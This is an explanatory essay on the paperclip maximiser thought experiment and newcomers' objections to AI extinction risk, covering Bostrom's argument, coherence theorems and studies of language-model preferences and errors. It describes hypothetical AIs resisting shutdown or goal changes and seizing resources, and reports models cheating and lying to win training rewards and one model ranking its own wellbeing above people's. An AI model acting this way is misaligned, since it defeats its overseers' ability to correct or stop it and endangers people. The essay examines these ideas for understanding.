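# Why the paperclip maximiser is hard to grasp, and the questions newcomers ask about extinction risk from AI

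## The paperclip maximiser and the questions students ask about it

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It is far more capable than its makers and wipes out humanity while making more paperclips. It does so because people might switch it off and because it could use their atoms, not because it has anything against them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, published the idea in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) and returned to it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It has since become a standard way to introduce the claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and newcomers tend to ask the same few questions about it.

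In this literature, an *agent* is a system that chooses actions according to their expected effect on some outcome. A driver who leaves the motorway because she expects the back road to get her home sooner is acting as an agent. Being at home with her family is her *final goal*, which she pursues for its own sake. Reaching the back road is an *instrumental goal*, which she pursues only because it helps her get home, and she would drop it if the motorway cleared. A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic, but it isn't a superintelligence because it can't do anything else. Bostrom excluded the chess computer Deep Blue for a similar reason.

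*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI pursues and what its makers or users want. A mild example is a video site whose software picks whatever clip will keep a viewer watching when the viewer wanted to go to sleep. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A flu that killed one person in ten would be terrible but not an existential catastrophe, because the survivors could rebuild. A *language model*, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer requests or carry out tasks. Bostrom's paper came out nineteen years before ChatGPT, so the thought experiment was not describing chatbots, and some of the trouble people have with it today comes from assuming that it was.

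### What Bostrom wrote

Paperclips appear twice in the 2003 paper. The first time is in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from earlier technologies, where Bostrom says that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. He thought a superintelligence could want only to serve humanity and have no wish to rebel. It could equally have a completely arbitrary sole goal, such as making paperclips, and resist any attempt to change it. Here the example only illustrates the range of possible minds. It counts equally against the fear of a robot uprising and against trust in a machine's good nature, since both assume a human psychology.

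In the second passage, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting superintelligence turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom then described a subtler failure, in which the machine creates a world that people might now call desirable but that turns out to be a "false utopia", where things essential to human flourishing have been lost for good. He concluded that people would face the least overall risk if they built superintelligence as soon as possible and with great care, because it could then protect them from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

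The version in *Superintelligence* is set in a factory. In a reader's paraphrase, from Microcosmographia's *Every Paragraph A Doomsday* (2015), somebody sets up an AI to maximise the factory's paperclip production, and it ends up converting the whole observable universe into paperclips. The case is an example of what Bostrom called malignant failures, which involve human extinction and leave no second try. In *Superintelligence 12*, her notes for a 2014 reading group on the book, Katja Grace points out that such failures presuppose a great deal of success. An engineer who botches the job gets a machine that does very little.

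Bostrom classed the paperclip AI as a case of "infrastructure profusion", where an AI turns most of the available resources into equipment for its goal, harming people in the process. He used a separate category, "perverse instantiation", for an AI that satisfies a request in a destructive way its maker didn't foresee. The difference is small, but it affects how one understands the story. The factory owner gets the paperclips he wanted, but he failed to set a limit.

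Giving the maximiser a stopping point is harder than it sounds. Suppose the owner asks for a million paperclips, and the outcome scores 1 if at least a million exist and 0 if they don't. An agent that maximises the expected score is then maximising the probability that the million exist. Suppose it has made and counted them, and is 99.9999 per cent sure. It could raise that to 99.99999 per cent by counting again, making spares and building better instruments. The gain is less than one in a million, but nothing offsets it, because the score doesn't include the steel, the electricity or the effect on the neighbours. The figures are only illustrative, but the reasoning is Bostrom's. He argues that an agent that handles evidence sensibly never gives exactly zero probability to the hypothesis that it has failed. The philosopher John Danaher quoted the passage in his summary of the chapter for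 IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies.

The result depends on how simple the score is. If the score included even a small penalty for each tonne of steel used, the agent would stop once another check lost more points than it gained. Danaher considered letting the agent stop once it is, say, 95 per cent sure of success. Bostrom replied that nothing guarantees the agent would choose a route to 95 per cent that a human would find natural. In his summary for IEET, Danaher admitted that he did not know what to make of this, though he thought Bostrom might be right. Bostrom meets each proposed fix with a further possibility, however far-fetched, and it is hard to say what standard of plausibility to apply to a mind so much more capable than ours.

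The encyclopaedia entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to give an AI this goal and it carries little emotional weight, whereas curing cancer or winning wars would appeal to listeners' loyalties. But because nobody would set this goal, listeners find it silly, and the argument then seems silly too.

Retellings have added other difficulties. In *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, a press piece on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the machine starts by collecting paperclips, works out that it would get more if it were smarter, improves its own algorithm, and moves on to buying and stealing them. The piece attributes the danger to an agent that "lacks common sense". This is close to the reverse of Bostrom's account in the book, where the AI may fully understand what its programmers meant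 and have no reason to care. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, objects that the factory version places the mistake in the instruction given to the AI, when it should be in how the AI acquired its goals.

### The argument in five steps

As a story, the thought experiment gives a doubter little to get hold of. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. People build a highly capable agent, at the limit a superintelligence.
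2. The agent has a final goal that leaves people out.
3. The agent acquires means to that goal, such as materials, money, computing power and improvements to itself.
4. The agent resists interference, including attempts to switch it off or to change its goal.
5. People lose, because the agent is stronger than they are and can use the resources they live on and consist of.

Bostrom's claims about the first step were fairly modest in 2003. He saw no good reason to assume there was only a negligible chance that superintelligence would arrive within the lifetime of some people then alive. He also thought a general superintelligence, able to make its own plans, would be better described as an autonomous agent than as a tool.

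The second step depends on the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom claimed that an arbitrary goal is possible. In a 2014 interview, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he went much further and held that most final goals an artificial agent might have would lead to the destruction of humanity if the agent were capable enough to achieve them fully. An obvious objection is that engineers do not choose goals at random, so a count of possible goals does not by itself show which ones a company will build into its product. Bostrom's answer in the same interview was that nobody yet knew how to identify a goal that would truly benefit humanity, or how to build a superintelligence that had it. The dispute over the second step is therefore about how well engineers can find one of the few safe goals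 and build a system that has it.

Steps three and four rest on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to share instrumental goals such as survival and acquiring resources. A paperclip maximiser can make more paperclips if it has more steel and nobody switches it off. Bostrom gave a short argument in 2003 for the part about changing goals. An agent whose top goal is X judges any change to itself by that goal, so it has no reason to become something that wants Y if it expects this to make X less likely. He was arguing that a friendly superintelligence would go on caring about people, but the same reasoning implies that a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal.

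Bostrom also limited the argument to minds with a definite goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, a condition that most retellings leave out. He allowed that it need not apply to humans, who have competing drives and ideals and may have no top goal. Whether it applies to a given AI therefore depends on the AI's internal structure, and in 2003 he was recommending that people build AI with an explicit top goal.

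The last step also assumes that the first superintelligence could obtain a decisive advantage over every other intelligence in the world, which Danaher, in the summary for IEET, called the first mover thesis. Without that assumption, a paperclip maximiser is a dangerous nuisance that other agents, human or artificial, might contain. With it, Bostrom's interview gives two independent reasons the machine might kill people. It might want to stop them from switching it off, and it might want their atoms.

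The argument works only if all five steps hold. Someone who gives each step a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument a 59 per cent chance, while someone who gives each step 50 per cent should give the whole 3 per cent. A newcomer's question can therefore seriously weaken the argument even if it challenges only one step. For the same reason, two people can agree about nearly everything here and still disagree widely about how likely the conclusion is.

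### Two classrooms

In *Robert Miles Makes Accessible AI Safety Videos*, a post on his personal website, Johnson (2023) recalls introducing a small group of students in class to the long-term risks of AI, using "some thought experiment like the paperclip maximizer". The students had many questions, and he lists six. Would it be like *Terminator*? Why would it have a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers)? Wouldn't it be smart enough to see that maximising paperclips is a dumb goal? Why would it want to acquire resources or improve itself? What makes anyone think it would become superintelligent? Why couldn't people just turn it off? He thought these were all great questions but had no time to go through them, and he came away believing that the group lacked the background to understand why the machine would behave as he described.

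This is thin evidence. Johnson was writing from memory, described the questions as "along the lines of" what he heard, and didn't say when the class took place or how many students were in it. He was recommending Robert Miles's introductory videos, which explain AI safety to a general audience, and a story about students without the background suits that purpose. Still, the questions seem realistic, because other people have asked them independently. An interviewer asked Bostrom the *Terminator* and off-switch questions in 2014, and a reader commenting on Oxford University Press's copy of the interview called the paperclip goal "nonsensical" for a superhuman mind.

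The second account is much fuller. In 2026, an instructor who teaches global politics at an urban public university in the United States wrote up how students there were thinking about AI. The material came from spring semester classes, a summer class, and a day-long workshop that the instructor moderated for a student organisation. Every student in the courses submitted written responses before class, and those who chose to speak then joined a discussion. These students had done readings and heard lectures on AI, its geopolitics and its risks. They had also nearly finished building a piece of software with Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic that writes programs on request. Few of them had technical training.

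The students found the paperclip maximiser an interesting parable but rejected it. They generally agreed that a highly capable system would understand what its user meant, that an AI cannot want anything because it does nothing until someone types a prompt, and that talk of extinction distracts from urgent problems such as lost jobs.

The instructor warns that the write-up summarises the discussions, with no tallies for most views, and that opinions varied on every issue. Students who volunteer to speak may differ from those who stay silent, the people at the workshop had chosen to spend a day on AI, and the instructor's own views probably influenced what the classes thought. Another teacher, who had taught undergraduates at a state school that year, replied that the arguments for existential risk had convinced some students there, but that many others were sceptical in various ways. Neither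 the instructor's account nor Johnson's comes from a representative sample, so they show which objections real listeners raise but not how common each objection is.

They also bear on Johnson's diagnosis of missing background. If that were the whole problem, readings, lectures and a term of hands-on work should have removed much of it. The 2026 students had all three, yet they were more confident in their rejection than Johnson's group, who put their doubts as questions. The 2026 students may well have had the wrong background, since an introduction to AI at the end of a politics course may say little about why an agent would protect its goal. But experience with AI also gave them an objection that is not on Johnson's list, the one about prompts, which someone who had never used a chatbot is unlikely to have thought of.

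The two groups raised eight distinct questions, counting the *Terminator* question and the complaint about distraction as one. Most are challenges to a particular step in the argument.

| Question | What it denies | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Why would an AI have a utility function? | That the system ranks outcomes and acts on the ranking | 1 |
| How can a program that only answers prompts want anything? | That there is an agent at all | 1 |
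| Would it not understand what we meant? | That a capable AI would end up with a goal its makers did not intend | 2 |
| Would it not realise that the goal is dumb? | That high intelligence can go with a worthless goal | 2 |
| Why would it seek resources or improve itself? | That the goal leads to expansion | 3 |
| Why could we not just switch it off? | That resistance would occur, or would work | 4 and 5 |
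| Would it become superintelligent, and would that give it power? | That the agent is capable enough to win | 1 and 5 |
| Is it science fiction, hype or a distraction? | That the argument deserves the attention it gets | None |

The doubt in the last row is about the companies' motives, while the others are about the argument itself. Someone could accept all five steps and still think the companies that repeat them have something to gain, or reject step two while trusting that the companies are sincere. The students of 2026 did not separate the two doubts. They thought the danger was unreal and inferred that nobody building the technology could sincerely believe in it.

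### The parable in September 2026

The thought experiment reached a wide audience again in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that his former employer and its rival OpenAI were racing to build technology that "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on steering and controlling future AI systems, publicly backed him within minutes and put the risk of extinction over the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Newspapers then had to explain how AI could cause human extinction. *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a Wall Street Journal explainer published in the Hindustan Times, defines misalignment as AI systems pursuing goals in ways that ignore or conflict with human well-being, and describes a machine that turns all matter on Earth, including humans, into paperclips. It also covers more recent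 examples, including a swarm of OpenAI's agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

An Associated Press explainer later in the month, published in the Los Angeles Times as *How AI could put humanity at risk*, also tells the story but gets it wrong. It presents the paperclip factories as an example of the "false utopia", a goal that people might see as desirable until they have lost what matters. Bostrom's paper treats these as separate failures, and the paperclip case involves no utopia. The explainer also uses superintelligence as another name for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI at about the human level. This makes the machine's victory in step five look far less likely than it does under Bostrom's definition. The explainer quotes Coxon, who wrote that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey" and that he needed to work on explaining them.

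## Why would an AI have a utility function?

An AI might not have a utility function. Writers on AI risk give the paperclip maximiser one, a numerical score for outcomes, partly because this makes its behaviour easy to reason about. Some have also argued that any sufficiently capable AI will behave as if it had a utility function, even if nobody programs one in. This claim is much stronger, and critics have found faults in it.

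### Paperclips as numbers

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe a paperclip AI whose utility rises with the number of paperclips in existence "and is affected by nothing else". In the simplest version, the utility U of an outcome is just the number of paperclips in it. An agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it also needs a way to take account of chance. The usual one is *expected utility*:

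EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o

For each possible action, an expected utility maximiser multiplies the probability of each outcome given that action by the outcome's utility, then adds up the results. It takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose the agent can use either a machine that makes 1,000 paperclips for certain or one that has a 1 per cent chance of making 1,000,000 and otherwise makes none. The first has an expected utility of 1,000. The second has 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, so the agent picks it, even though it will get nothing 99 times out of 100. A more cautious agent could use the square root of the number of paperclips as its utility. The certain thousand is then worth about 31.6 and the gamble 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so this agent takes the thousand. Both agents care only about paperclips, but they differ in how much they will risk to get more.

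Anything that U leaves out has no weight. If one plan yields 1,000 paperclips and leaves the neighbouring town alone, and another yields 1,001 and flattens the town, an agent that counts only paperclips chooses the second. The town can affect the agent's choice only by affecting the number of paperclips, for example if the townspeople mine the iron.

### Telling it to stop at 100

Listeners usually reply that the owner should tell the AI to stop at 100 paperclips. This fails for the same reason as Bostrom's request for a million. Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if at least 100 paperclips exist and 0 otherwise, and it is 99 per cent sure that it has made 100. Stopping now has an expected utility of 0.99, and endless rechecking would raise this to 0.9999, so the agent keeps checking.

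Suppose we now subtract 0.01 for each extra action. Even if one recount were enough to reach 0.9999, the total would be 0.9999 − 0.01 = 0.9899, which is less than 0.99, so the agent stops.

The agent stops only because recounting would leave it 0.0001 worse off. With a penalty of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the recount would bring the total to 0.9989, so the agent would recount. Too large a penalty would make the agent useless. If each paperclip took one action and every action carried the 0.01 penalty, the penalties for 100 paperclips would add up to 1.00, which is more than the 0.99 the paperclips could bring in, so the agent would do best by never starting.

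In the toy case, the designer knows all the probabilities and can adjust the penalty until it works. In a real factory, the designer must first decide what counts as one action, and founding a company that recounts paperclips for ever might count as one. It would make more sense to penalise effects, such as steel used or people harmed. But then the designer must set a penalty for every effect that matters, and any effect left off the list goes unpenalised, as the town did. Limits can still be useful. Engineers cap time and spending in ordinary software, and rough caps work well when a program can't do much. Choosing them gets harder as the agent gets more ways to affect the world.

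### The money pump and the theorem

All of this assumes that somebody gave the AI a utility function. Some AI safety writers have argued for years that an AI would end up with one anyway. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), traces this argument to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

One argument that an AI would have a utility function starts with an agent whose preferences run in a circle. The agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by more than a penny, and it owns A. A trader offers it C for A and a penny, then B for C and a penny, then A for B and a penny. The agent accepts each time and ends up owning A again, three pence poorer. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. The agent has followed a *dominated strategy*, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. According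 to the argument, a sufficiently capable agent would not let this happen, so its preferences will be consistent, and an agent with consistent preferences acts as an expected utility maximiser.

This simple pump fails against an agent that foresees all three offers. It knows that taking B would lead it to A, which it likes less than C, so it pays one penny for C and stops there. Philosophers have therefore designed more elaborate pumps meant to work even on agents that know every offer in advance.

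The step from consistency to maximisation relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. It concerns *lotteries*, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. They proved that an agent's preferences between lotteries match the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

1. *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
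2. *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, provided that it gets the same thing, Z, if the chance doesn't come off.
4. *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when the chance of X is high enough, and worse than Y when it is low enough.

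The utilities come from the agent's choices between gambles. The best outcome, say a million paperclips, has a utility of 1, and the worst, no paperclips, has a utility of 0. The utility of 1,000 paperclips is the chance of winning at which the agent is indifferent between 1,000 paperclips for certain and a gamble that yields either a million or none. That chance is 0.1 per cent for the agent that counts paperclips and about 3.2 per cent for the cautious agent that uses square roots.

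Miller and colleagues give a common version of the theorem, that a rational agent must have preferences that a utility function can represent. This is true if "rational" means satisfying the theorem's axioms. But the theorem doesn't cover money pumps or which agents will satisfy the axioms, so a prediction about machines needs a further argument that capable machines will satisfy them.

### Any behaviour maximises something

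Even an AI that satisfied all four axioms might not be pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this point in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) by constructing a utility function that can be fitted to any system. The function U(h, a) is 1 if a is the action the system would take after history h, and 0 if it isn't. The system scores 1 at every step, so it maximises U. Even a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function of this kind, though it has no use for steel or money and won't stop anyone from unplugging it.

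A utility function can describe a system without being anywhere inside it. Physicists can describe light as taking the quickest path between two points without supposing that it compares routes. But a traditional chess program does contain something like a utility function. A programmer can find the lines of code that score a position, raise the value of a bishop, and see the program give up its bishops less readily.

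Shah's critics mostly accept his logic but think it misses something. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez argues that a system will look goal-directed whenever it is useful to model it as a maximiser. The twitching robot's utility function only restates its behaviour, so it is no more useful than a list of twitches. By contrast, someone who knows only that a chess program plays to win can predict a lot about its moves in positions nobody has seen before.

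In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) instead treats coherence as a pressure on systems that already have preferences. Such a system loses things it values when it acts on its preferences inconsistently. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from her research group AI Impacts, leaves open how strong this pressure is.

The money pump argument also depends on the premise that advanced AIs will care about outcomes. Ending up three pence poorer matters only to an agent that cares about what it owns at the end. An agent that liked swapping for its own sake could go round the circle for ever and get exactly what it prefers. The best support for the premise about outcomes comes from how companies train AI. A developer who rewards a system for finished work will tend to weed out behaviour that goes round in circles. This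 is a good reason to expect AIs that pursue outcomes, but it is an empirical claim about training and could be wrong.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley objects to the axioms themselves, above all completeness. Somebody choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album might have no preference between them. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two pots of ten dollars would make them prefer that pot. But they may well still have no preference. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and an agent with even one gap can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser.

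A trader could try to exploit the gap. The agent owns the egg and a dollar, and swaps them for the album, since it prefers neither option to the other. It then swaps the album for the egg alone, again having no preference, and has lost a dollar. But its preferences didn't force it to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album.

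He also shows that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last trade to the first. Such an agent never moves to a stage where every option is worse than something it is giving up, so it always has an acceptable choice left.

If this is right, it also weakens the case for the other axioms. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. The other results that people cite don't justify the axioms either. Dutch book arguments, which show how a bookmaker can exploit someone whose probabilities don't add up, concern beliefs and place no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem assumes completeness and transitivity.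 Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that agents risk following dominated strategies unless they act as expected utility maximisers.

A defender of the coherence argument could give up the word "theorem" and say only that capable AIs will avoid obvious waste, but that doesn't help much, because Thornley's agent avoids it too. A better reply is that each option the agent turns down can fill in a little more of its ranking. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, for example, it acts as though the album were better than the egg alone, a ranking it didn't have before. Over time it may come to look more like a maximiser, though it is unclear how far this would go in an agent that made thousands of choices.

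### Do language models have one?

Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, so researchers have to infer any preferences from what it does. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this for 23 models, using 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They repeated each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers.

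They then looked for a set of utilities that would reproduce the choices. Since models sometimes answer the same question differently, they gave each outcome a bell curve instead of a single number. The centre of the curve is the outcome's average utility, and the width shows how much that utility varies. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0, and both curves have a variance of 1, the model should choose the first outcome about 76 per cent of the time. If the curves also predict choices that the researchers didn't use to fit them, the model's preferences are fairly consistent.

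The fit improved steadily with the size of the model. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a circle like the one in the money pump, whereas tossing a coin for each pair would produce circles in 25 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected utility of its prizes. The researchers could also estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, more accurately in larger models.

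To find out whether models act on these rankings, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models chose the option with the highest utility just over 60 per cent of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o in effect valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. But larger models generally ranked outcomes lower if those outcomes gave AIs coercive power, which someone worried about paperclip maximisers would not have predicted.

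The study is good evidence that a utility function describes the stated choices of large language models fairly well, but weaker evidence that the models contain one. If researchers can read a ranking from a network's activity, the information is there, but the network may not use it to choose. In the open questions, even the best models departed from their rankings more than a third of the time. The answers were also about imagined situations, where the model gave up nothing by choosing. A system could have learned a consistent ranking from human writing without being disposed to bring about the outcome it ranks highest.

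The method also can't test Thornley's objection properly. A model that must answer A or B can't report a preferential gap. If it always picks whichever option comes first, its score pooled across both orders is 50–50, the same as if it were indifferent. To find gaps, the researchers would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model then favoured it.

### A maximiser or a hot mess

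A later study from an Anthropic fellowship programme, *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), looked at mistakes instead of preferences. It examined whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal at all.

Their method splits error into two parts, *bias* and *variance*. Suppose two clerks should each order 100 boxes. One always orders 120. The other orders 80 half the time and 120 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 400. The first clerk's error is all bias, because he misses by the same amount every time. The second clerk's error is all variance, because his orders average 100 but are scattered around it. In general, average squared error equals bias squared plus variance. The researchers call the share that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first clerk and 1 for the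 second. A paperclip maximiser would be like the first clerk, missing what people want in the same direction every time.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small reasoning models from OpenAI and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. In every case, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Since harder questions take longer, they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

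The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As these models grew, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably. The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

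The blogger RobertM disputed this conclusion in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). Error-incoherence measures how much of a system's error comes from variance rather than bias, not how often the system fails. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost 1 but hardly ever fail, so its high score would be little comfort if it were working against people. RobertM also thought the results on size suggested that larger models are more consistent. The small models in the bowl experiment missed because they lacked the skill, which is weak evidence about a capable system that aims at something else.

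The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison between long and short attempts. On many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning may reach only a few of the possible answers, while a long one can reach many. The scatter would then come from the questions rather than the models. One of the researchers replied to RobertM that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. The researchers have since revised the paper and Anthropic's web page about it, where they now call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

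The results on long tasks are the most solid, at least as a correlation. But they bear less on the paperclip maximiser than the conclusion suggests. The researchers explain that their tasks had clear right answers, and that they believed the models' training goals were close to what people intended. In the paperclip story the goal is wrong, because the factory owner asks for as many paperclips as possible. The researchers worry that when a training goal is wrong, bias will come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model pursues the wrong goal more reliably.

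The two studies can both be right, though one found models becoming more consistent with size and the other found them erratic. Mazeika and colleagues pooled many answers to each question, which removes scatter. When Hägele and colleagues averaged a model's answers in groups, the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group. A model can therefore have a stable ranking on average and still behave erratically on any one occasion. This matters because an agent acting in the world often gets only one attempt and can't undo what it has done.

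### The risk argument without a utility function

The argument for extinction risk depends on an AI that keeps pushing towards some outcome in many situations and despite obstacles. The AI does not have to be able to rank every pair of outcomes, let alone store a number for each. An agent with gaps in its preferences can still prefer more steel to less. Sailors and settlers wiped out the dodo without trying to, though their preferences were surely inconsistent. So the lack of a literal utility function is not much reassurance by itself.

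The objections count more strongly against the claim that dangerous maximisers are inevitable. If every capable AI had to maximise expected utility, designers would have to find a utility function that was safe to maximise. No theorem shows this, so they can also try to build agents that do limited tasks, or agents with a preferential gap between carrying on and being switched off. Endless recounting of paperclips is also less of a worry, because it depends on an agent that maximises a single number and has no penalty for extra effort.

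Someone who was almost certain of the first step because of the coherence argument should therefore be less certain. But there are other reasons to expect such agents. As RobertM points out, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are working hard to build systems that can reliably solve very difficult problems over long periods. They have commercial reasons to do this whether or not the coherence argument holds.

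## How can a program that only answers prompts want anything?

A program can pursue an outcome without feeling any desire for it, and it can keep doing so for days after a single prompt. This answers much of the objection that AI has no wants. But the AI agents of 2026 mostly lack goals that last from one task to the next, unlike the paperclip maximiser, whose goal never ends.

### The objection from prompts

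The politics students of 2026, whose instructor posts online as dvd, argued that ChatGPT does nothing until somebody types a prompt, and that what it then does reflects that prompt. They thought the same of agents such as Claude Code, which builds what its user tells it to and never starts a project of its own. They thought that an AI may be much smarter than a bacterium but lacks the initiative that makes a bacterium act, and that training can't supply it.

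If an AI that only answers prompts doesn't want anything, it has no reason to scheme, because it has no goals for people to obstruct. It might cause a meltdown at a nuclear power plant through incompetence, but it would stop when somebody told it to.

The usual reply is that the AI only has to act *as if* it wanted something. The students rejected this too. They expected that an AI prompted to go out and make the world a better place would act for a while, then check in with the user, and would stop if the user told it to. They were predicting how AI will behave, not just objecting to the word "want", so evidence can count for or against their view.

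Many experts hold a similar view. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 37 per cent of the 111 AI experts surveyed agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives. The average answer was 3.06 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), which is almost neutral. People working in industry averaged 3.50 and academics 3.09. Even AI safety researchers disagreed only mildly, averaging 2.57, though there were just ten of them. These figures are rough, because only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied.

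In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls making this objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky in a three-hour conversation, recorded in January 2025 but never released. He mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone, and he doubted that it had any.

By October 2026, Gowers was calling his earlier objections "layer-1" arguments, meaning the ones that occur to people when they first think about a subject. These arguments have well-known rejoinders, which have rejoinders of their own, forming further layers. He had started reading about the risk after agreeing to advise a new institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. He remains very uncertain how likely extinction is and doesn't try to persuade readers of any particular figure, but he no longer thinks the layer-1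 arguments are enough to dismiss the danger.

### What it means for a chess program to want to win

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the chess program Stockfish to discuss wanting. *Consciousness Still Matters*, an essay in The Hinternet critical of the book, quotes their answer to whether Stockfish "wants" to win: "That's between you and your dictionary."

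The argument for extinction risk uses "want" only to describe behaviour. A system wants an outcome, in this sense, if it reaches that outcome from many starting points and finds another route when something blocks the first. A ball rolling downhill doesn't qualify, because it stops in the first hollow. A thermostat barely qualifies, since it can only turn the heating on or off. The chess program Stockfish qualifies easily within a game. If its opponent defends one side of the board, it attacks on the other, and it will give up its queen if that leads to checkmate.

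*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Dutch university research group Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects that the program "has no goals: we have", because people wrote the algorithm and told it which moves to consider. This is a fair point about where the goal came from. But a heat-seeking missile also gets its goal from the people who built and fired it, and that makes it no less dangerous to the pilot it is chasing.

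One participant in the forum discussion *Chess bots do not have goals* makes a better objection, arguing that being "goal-oriented" is not a simple property, that it is hard to build a goal-oriented agent even on purpose, and that many useful agents are not goal-oriented. Stockfish, for example, defends its king but does nothing to stop someone from unplugging it, because it considers only chess moves. The chess example therefore shows that a machine can pursue an outcome without an inner life, but not that a language model does so, or that any machine does so across the whole range of things people care about.

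### How training could produce wants

Once a language model can predict text, developers train it further by trial and error, a method called *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Suppose a model is learning to repair faulty software and gets a point whenever the repaired program passes its tests. When its first repair fails, it gives up nine times out of ten and otherwise tries a different repair. Giving up never earns a point, but trying again works 30 per cent of the time. The training algorithm strengthens behaviour that earns points, so the model gives up less often, without anyone having to instruct it to persist. If this happens across thousands of different tasks, the model may acquire a general habit of looking for another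 approach when the first one fails.

In *Screaming in a windowless van*, the commentator Andrew Brown describes how this kind of training works in programs that play games. He reports a suggestion that what a program learns this way can be thought of as its internal motivation. Brown doesn't expect superhuman AI, and he reports a claim that the method fails outside simple settings such as two-dimensional video games, because the real world is too varied. That claim is out of date, because companies now use trial and error to train language models to write software and operate computers.

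Christiano and Wiblin (2026) argue in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Christiano, whose lectures the piece presents, helped invent the method of training language models on human feedback. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A model that does this is behaving like Stockfish when its attack runs into a defence. The students who said that training can't impart wanting may be right about felt desire, but training can produce this kind of persistence.

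### One prompt, thousands of actions

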